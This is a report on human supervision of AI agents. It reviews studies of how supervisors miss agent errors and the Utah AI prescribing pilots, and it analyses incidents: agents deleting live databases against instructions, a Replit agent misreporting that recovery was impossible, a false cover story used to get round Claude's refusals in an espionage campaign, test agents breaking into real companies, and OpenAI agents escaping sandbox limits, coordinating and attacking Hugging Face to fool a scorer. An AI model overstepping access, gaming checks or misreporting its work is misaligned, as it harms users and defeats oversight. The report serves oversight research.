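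A supervisor has formal control if she has the authority and the means to approve, stop or reject what the agent does. She has effective control if she also understands what the agent is doing well enough, and early enough, to use that power when the agent is wrong.

Suppose the nightly repair agent makes a failing invoice test pass by changing how the product rounds sales tax. All the tests now pass, and the engineer on duty approves the fix in the morning. She has formal control because the fix can't be released without her approval, but she has effective control only if she would notice a wrong tax rule before the release.

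Formal control is fairly easy to check. A deployer can look up who has permission to approve or stop a run, then press the stop button and see whether the agent stops. Effective control is harder to check because approval records can look the same with or without it. For example, an agent might submit 100 fixes, five of them harmful. One engineer finds and rejects those five, while a hurried engineer rejects five at random. Both approve 95% of the fixes, but the hurried engineer has a 77% chance of approving all five harmful ones.

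The deployer can't tell these engineers apart without knowing which fixes were bad. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether the supervisor catches them.

Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, lists four requirements for effective oversight. The supervisor must know what the agent can and can't do, see what it is doing, have real control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. In the products Passi and Singh observed, companies tended to provide ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, which are easier to build than a readable account of what the agent has done. They tended to neglect the knowledge and visibility that make intervention useful.

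### Supervision before, during and after a run

Much of the work of supervising an agent comes before it starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the same large technology company. Nearly all used agents several times a week. The researchers asked what they did before, during and after a run, and found four kinds of oversight work:

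| When | What developers did | What made it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Before prompting | Wrote standing instructions and listed forbidden actions | They knew little about how the agent worked, and some kept the default settings |
| During planning | Drafted a plan with the agent, split up the task, sometimes wrote the key piece of code | They couldn't tell in advance how much detail the agent needed |
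| During the run | Glanced at logs, stopped runs that took unusually long | An agent that had gone wrong was hard to redirect |
| Afterwards | Read the changes, ran tests, asked another model for a review | There was a lot of unfamiliar code, and each correction meant reviewing it again |

One developer learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent alone with a large project. The agent would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. He now settles the requirements, design and task list with the agent before it writes any code. This gives him effective control over those decisions because he makes them while they are still easy to change.

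The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the tasks were small and the agent finished them quickly. Their findings therefore provide little evidence about how people supervise a six-hour run, where an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, 52% said they check the result at the end, 50% said they set limits beforehand, and 40% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

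Only 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About three-quarters look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% look harder when a request is unexpected. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said he would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

These figures are self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are. A third said they had become less careful over time. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents do, while nearly half of the interviewees described only partial understanding or none. The difference may arise because the two groups were different people, but people may also notice gaps in their understanding when they answer an interviewer's questions rather than tick a box.

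A supervisor can also permit more than she intends. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the task did not include.

### What people check instead of the work

Few supervisors can read everything an agent produces. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two American presidents whose birthplaces are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

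The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study therefore relied on shortcuts. Some judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and many skimmed summaries for anything odd. When the subject was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they all "looked legit".

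More time would not have helped him much, because he didn't know Go well enough to spot a subtle mistake. A developer who skips the code but writes very good tests may have more control than he did. Another interviewee argued that nobody needs to read the code if people take full responsibility for the tests and the tests capture everything the product should do. That is a lot to require of tests. In the invented tax example, they pass because nobody wrote one for the rounding rule.

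In a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh saw how a good result can hide a bad method. The team there was testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory averages the speeds for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The team found the problem only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

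A supervisor who knows the subject can sometimes check a method in seconds. In another task, the agent had to work out from video when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. This check doesn't catch every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks normal.

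### How many errors do people catch?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that measured this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its steps for the user.

The participants in the first study gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Of the 31 attempts they completed, 16 ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

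The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. People used each format on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

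For the final study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary display for four and the new one for the other four, and could search the web themselves. Their overall accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the new one, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful difference. The published averages also imply the counts in the first two rows below:

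| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers that people rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

So the small gain in accuracy came entirely from people no longer rejecting correct answers. The new display saved time, but people caught no more errors with it and felt surer of themselves when they were wrong. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the tasks were questions about shops and museums rather than the participants' own work. People might check more carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them, though several participants said they wouldn't make this much effort in everyday life.

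A better agent would give people fewer wrong answers to miss, but Passi and Singh argue that a very reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and the remaining failures are harder to notice. The three studies can't test this, since half of the answers in the final study were wrong and participants had good reason to be suspicious.

### Choices the agent did not report

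A supervisor can't correct a choice she doesn't know about. Other AI models now do some of the monitoring. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight models find choices that a person should check. The test included no human monitors, so it doesn't show how well a human supervisor would do.

In the part of the study closest to real use, the researchers took 100 coding sessions from Baumann and colleagues' collection and cut each one off just before the user objected. The monitoring model read what remained and had to name the choice that needed the user's attention. In one example, the agent's clean-up at the end of a session might have deleted saved data that the user wanted to keep.

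Two other AI models then scored how closely each answer matched the one that human reviewers had agreed on. The eight monitors averaged between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1. When software first grouped the record by request, action and response, the averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.52. The scores include partial matches, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean a monitor found half of the choices.

Monitors did worse on long sessions, where a person most needs the help. Three of the models, when given the raw record, cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of sessions in the shortest third and 42% of sessions in the longest third.

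The test may also be too easy in one respect, because it includes only choices that a user eventually objected to and leaves out any that nobody noticed.

The study also shows how the developers' habit of trusting tests can fail. The researchers made 500 changes to existing programs, each of which altered some documented behaviour, such as how a program calculates a score. They kept only changes that left every existing test passing, so a supervisor who looked only at the test results would have accepted all 500.

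### Does supervising erode the skills it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these problems will get worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation. When a machine takes over the routine work, the operator loses skill through lack of practice but still has to handle the rare, difficult failures. Because she seldom needs to step in, she also stops following events closely, so she has a poorer idea of what is going on when a serious failure comes.

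Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident, easy-to-skim summaries over correct work, which would make the next version harder to supervise.

The evidence for this argument is uneven, partly because it combines losses of attention, familiarity and skill. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents had become less careful, which suggests that people do lose attention. They also lose familiarity with the work. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that even a small change, such as a font size, took quite a while in code he hadn't written. The same would be true of a colleague's code, and it doesn't mean that he had become a worse programmer.

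Evidence that supervisors lose their underlying skills is much weaker. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and others in which students using coding agents completed more of their initial tasks but understood the code less well. Those students were still learning, so the study is better evidence about whether people acquire a skill than about whether experts lose one. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns chatbots or older kinds of automation. It includes early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is far from showing that a supervisor will miss an error. Samir Passi co-wrote three of the works discussed here (the developer interviews, the laboratory study and the skill-erosion paper), so their agreement is not fully independent.

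People may also learn to supervise agents, as they learned to use search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. That is a good reason to think supervising is harder to learn, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than newcomers, which could be a sign that they are learning, though nobody knows whether they interrupt at the right moments.

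It would be useful to test the paper's remedies. One is for supervisors to regularly do the underlying work without AI. A company could randomly assign half of its developers to do this one day a week and, after a year, compare how many planted errors each group caught. Other remedies include recording one's own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, taking enforced breaks, and not letting people approve work when they would benefit from the approval.

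### Stepping in only when it matters

One reply is that a supervisor only needs to be able to step in when it matters, not to approve every action, much as a senior surgeon can supervise a junior one without guiding every cut. Passi and Singh largely accept this. They say agents lose much of their value if users have to review everything, and they want companies to choose carefully where an agent should pause. The dispute is mostly about whether people will recognise the important moments.

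An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, partly supports the reply and partly undermines it. 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. They had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached, so asking for approval didn't guarantee control. But rules that people wrote in advance about which consequences to allow blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review it. People had also set most of these rules to "ask", which put the decision off until the agent was already running.

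Stepping in also depends on noticing that something is wrong, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants often didn't notice even when checking was their only job. The reply is strongest where a deployer can say beforehand which actions are serious. Suppose the nightly agent produces 50 fixes and the engineer has an hour to review them. If she reviews them all, she has 72 seconds for each. If a fixed rule holds back only changes to tax, payments or stored data, and there are three of those, she has 20 minutes for each. She controls those three much better, but a fourth dangerous fix that the rule misses would go out unreviewed.

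### How Utah is withdrawing doctors' approval

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot that moves from approving every decision to checking a few of them. An AI system from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and physicians' oversight loosens in three stages:

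| Patients | What a physician does | Can the physician prevent a wrong prescription? |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes, if the physician notices the mistake |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | No, but the physician can correct it |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | No, and may never see it |

The physicians lose formal control over individual prescriptions after the first 100 patients. How much effective control they lose depends on how well they were catching mistakes before. The short list of treatments still applies, and it limits the harm the system can do even when no physician is checking.

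The early stages also have to show whether the system is safe enough for the later ones, and 100 patients can't show very much. Suppose the system makes a serious mistake with one patient in 200. The chance that the physicians find no mistakes at all would be:

| Patients reviewed | If physicians notice every mistake | If they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 78% |
| 500 | 8% | 29% |

So a clean record after 100 patients would be quite likely even with this error rate. A clean record after 500 would be much better evidence, but only if the physicians are good at spotting mistakes. Weekly samples can reveal common problems but will miss most rare ones. If the system treated 200 patients a week and a physician checked 20 of them, the physician would have a 10% chance of reviewing any given mistake.

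Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has longer review stages. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The system also refers complex cases to clinicians. Renewals may get more review than new prescriptions because Doctronic's system covers nearly 200 drugs for chronic conditions, while Nolla's covers a few skin treatments.

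John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected to the renewal pilot, telling Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. The state's medical board urged Utah to suspend the pilot at once. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. This answers concerns about the first stage, but not about what happens after the reviews stop.

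Both pilots put graduated oversight into practice, an idea that also appears in the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. In Utah, each stage reportedly ends after a set number of patients. That number measures the system's experience but not its performance, so a stricter scheme would also set a maximum error rate for moving to the next stage.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla lasts 12 months and relaxes certain rules without endorsing the product. Apart from the relief the agreement grants, patients who are physically harmed can still seek legal remedies from the company.

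The acne pilot could also produce better evidence about supervision than most studies so far. Nolla could record how often physicians change a prescription at each stage. If they change very few, either the system is good or the physicians are approving out of habit. Adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions for fictitious patients to the review queue would help show which.

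## Who was in control when things went wrong?

Between July 2025 and July 2026, AI agents deleted two companies' databases, did most of the work in an espionage campaign, and broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. People set the original goal in every case. The agents did harm by accessing systems that their task did not require, except in the espionage campaign, where breaking in was the goal.

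### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people make software by describing what they want. The agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

Lemkin had called a freeze on changes, and AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* records that the agent had received repeated instructions not to make any. But the agent could still alter the database during the freeze. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post on the case, explains that the app, the database and the agent all ran inside Replit.

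When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted what it had done but told him that nobody could undo it. The Stack notes that he seemed to believe this, although Replit's documentation described a way to return an app and its database to an earlier state. Replit did recover the data. For a while, Lemkin didn't use the available remedy because he relied on the agent to tell him whether one existed.

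A similar deletion took nine seconds on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to run their businesses. Its founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system when it hit a problem with credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, and so deleted the live database.

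The agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete stored data. He says every Railway token had this much power. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that less powerful tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the route the agent used deleted the data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

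Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. Its standing rules forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them, though the rule it later quoted was about Git commands. A person would probably have seen that the reason for the rule applied to a live database too.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was quick for a person but more than sixty times as long as the deletion had taken. Only controls set up beforehand could have helped. After 30 hours Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data, but it had recovered it by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

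Both agents wrote confessions when asked, which much of the press coverage quoted. The confessions are weak evidence of why the agents acted, because a model writes such an explanation afterwards, and it may not describe what led to the action. Replit's agent was even wrong about whether its user could restore the data.

### An espionage campaign with people at the key steps

The espionage campaign was a failure of a different kind, because the agent mostly did what its users wanted. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group the company identified as Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

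People chose the targets and approved a few later steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the choice of what data to take. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10% to 20% of the total effort.

The people's share looks smaller when measured in time. In one example from Anthropic, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the agent worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the combined working time. Anthropic based its own estimate on the speed and volume of requests, without defining a unit of tactical work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports scepticism about the figure.

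None of these percentages measures control, since an operator may need only five minutes to decide whether to break into a government agency.

The operators also controlled what Claude knew. They told it that they worked for legitimate security firms, and they split the campaign into small tasks that looked harmless separately. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse to carry out such attacks, and the operators used the false story to get around that training. Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, so the operators had to check its claims.

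Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it identified them. The company does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed.

### Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by asking it to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In four such tests, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems instead. Anthropic examined these incidents in an assessment published in September 2026.

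Anthropic had set the goal and told Claude that it had no internet access. But Anthropic had misunderstood its testing partner, a company called Irregular, and the test machines were connected to the internet. None of the prompts stated which systems were part of the exercise. Each run then lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no messages from a person.

The models treated the evidence around them differently:

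- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach it and because the fictional target had the same name.
- **An internal research model** spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped its attack when it realised the mistake. When Anthropic reran the test from earlier points, the model usually carried on.
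- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software repository while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems installed the package.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after trying to abandon its task and finding that it could not.

Anthropic changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the first three cases closer to an operational failure, because Claude had believed its targets were simulated. By September, the company thought it had been too quick to accept what Claude wrote as evidence of what it believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness.

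The main evidence for this comes from experiments in which Anthropic edited the record of a run and let the model continue. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 was more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed once the record contained signs that nobody had authorised the attack. A clearer prompt might therefore have prevented some of the incidents, but depending on one would be risky.

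Nobody was watching closely enough to stop the runs. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, and found three cases the next day. The earliest dated from April. The Opus 4.6 case dated from January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed the break-ins.

Irregular had also set up a test in which a Meta model entered another company's system, and it told NPR (2026) that the two developers' incidents were of the same nature. Google has confirmed that its Gemini models broke into companies' systems during tests, three of them according to The Indian Express (September 2026). In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our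 alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI meant to keep its agents offline and apart from each other, but they got around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this happened while the company was running several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. The set included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, some of which had no solution. The agents turned a server that supplied software packages into a message board, and used previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

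Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

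OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either way, the agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set. Most of them already had the right answer but believed the scorer would check how they had got it. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

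Agents got much of their instruction from one another. During its active periods, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Another paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part. An agent's behaviour depended partly on what it saw others doing, as in Vaid's experiments on cheating.

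OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an alert, on-call staff trace similar activity to a test and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 to 7 July | Responders find that agents have taken over the package server, repair it and allow testing to resume |
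| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it stops the tests |

These dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report. The most revealing is 27 June, two weeks before the attack. By then, the on-call staff had found both the message board and the agents' use of the server to get around the network's limits. They could have had the run stopped, but they did not recognise how serious the situation was. The leaders of the July response did not understand the messages either.

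SiliconANGLE reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its systems before OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning but had not been running it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

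### A test of staying within the authorised target

OpenAI later built a test based on the incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

A test like this can show that a known failure has become much rarer under the conditions tested. Even if each model had made only 20 attempts, chance alone would almost never produce such a large gap.

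A test with no failures can't establish that the failure is gone. If Astra stayed within bounds in all 100 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 attempts without a failure, it could still be as high as 0.3%. In July, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. At a rate of 0.3%, about 30 of every 10,000 agents would attack something they shouldn't. A single agent was enough to start the main message board.

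The rate also depends heavily on the situation. Sol scored 48% on this test but 0.29% on OpenAI's separate benchmark for circumvention. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, so the 48% is not the rate customers would see.

When Anthropic tried to recreate the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic doubts how well the results carry over to real systems. Its earlier tests had also failed to predict the incidents, because none of them combined mixed evidence about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

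### Which incidents become public

Published incidents are a skewed sample of what goes wrong with agents. Lemkin and Crane both posted about their losses online, but researchers won't hear about a small company that restores its files and tells nobody. Incidents that a person stopped in time are even less likely to become news, so the public record can't show how often human control works.

AI developers may be over-represented because they keep detailed records and can search them. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which an agent had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. It later searched around 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four it reported. Most deployers probably could not run searches like these. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had made a public disclosure.

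Companies choose much of what outsiders learn. Meta would not give NPR more details of what its model had done. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, which excluded the early events in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say they noted any important removals. They also admit that they feared discouraging other companies from inviting reviewers and that this influenced their drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

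Incident databases can add their own errors. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries. It has two entries for the Meta incident, so anyone counting entries would count the event twice. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that the model altered another company's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no damage. The monitor's entry on PocketOS, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists significant data loss, although Railway later recovered the data.

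After the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote a letter calling for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure for the most advanced models. Mandatory disclosure would make the record of such tests more complete, but it would not show what happens when an ordinary company's agent deletes the wrong file.

### Goals, instructions or access?

There is little evidence that these agents harmed anyone while pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. The Hugging Face agents came closest, since some stopped working on their individual tasks to gather access and information for the group, but the group was still trying to pass OpenAI's test. The agents did choose harmful subgoals, such as the deletion at PocketOS, which nobody there had suggested.

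Vague instructions explain part of the harm. Anthropic thinks its agents would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompts had stated clearly which systems were in scope. But Lemkin had told his agent not to change anything, and it deleted his database anyway.

Excess access is the most common factor. This alone proves little, because an agent can't harm a system it can't reach, so it is more useful to ask whether the job needed the access. Lemkin's agent did not need to alter a live database during a freeze, a routine job on a test copy did not need a token that could delete customers' bookings, and the Claude tests were supposed to run offline. In all these cases, people could have removed the access without making the job harder.

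The Hugging Face incident fits this explanation less well. OpenAI had thought about access and given its agents a restricted way to install software, but they broke through the restrictions. The more avoidable mistake was letting the tests continue after the warnings in May and June. Access also doesn't determine how an agent will act, since some agents on the message board refused to join the attack.

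| | Replit | PocketOS | Espionage campaign | Claude tests | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Lemkin | PocketOS | The operators | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who gave instructions? | Lemkin, who forbade changes | PocketOS and Cursor, but the agent chose to delete | The operators at key steps, Claude in between | Anthropic, only at the start | OpenAI at the start, then other agents |
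| What linked the agent to the systems it harmed? | Replit's shared platform | A token with more power than its owner knew | Break-ins that the operators approved | A configuration error | Flaws that the agents found |
| Who could have stopped it? | Replit, by enforcing the freeze | PocketOS or Railway, but only beforehand | The operators, or Anthropic by banning accounts | Anthropic or Irregular | OpenAI, from late May |
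| Who noticed? | Lemkin | Crane | Anthropic | Anthropic | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| How long did it take? | Unclear | Under ten minutes | Unknown, as the start date is not public | Up to about seven months | Nine days for OpenAI to link the attack to its agents |
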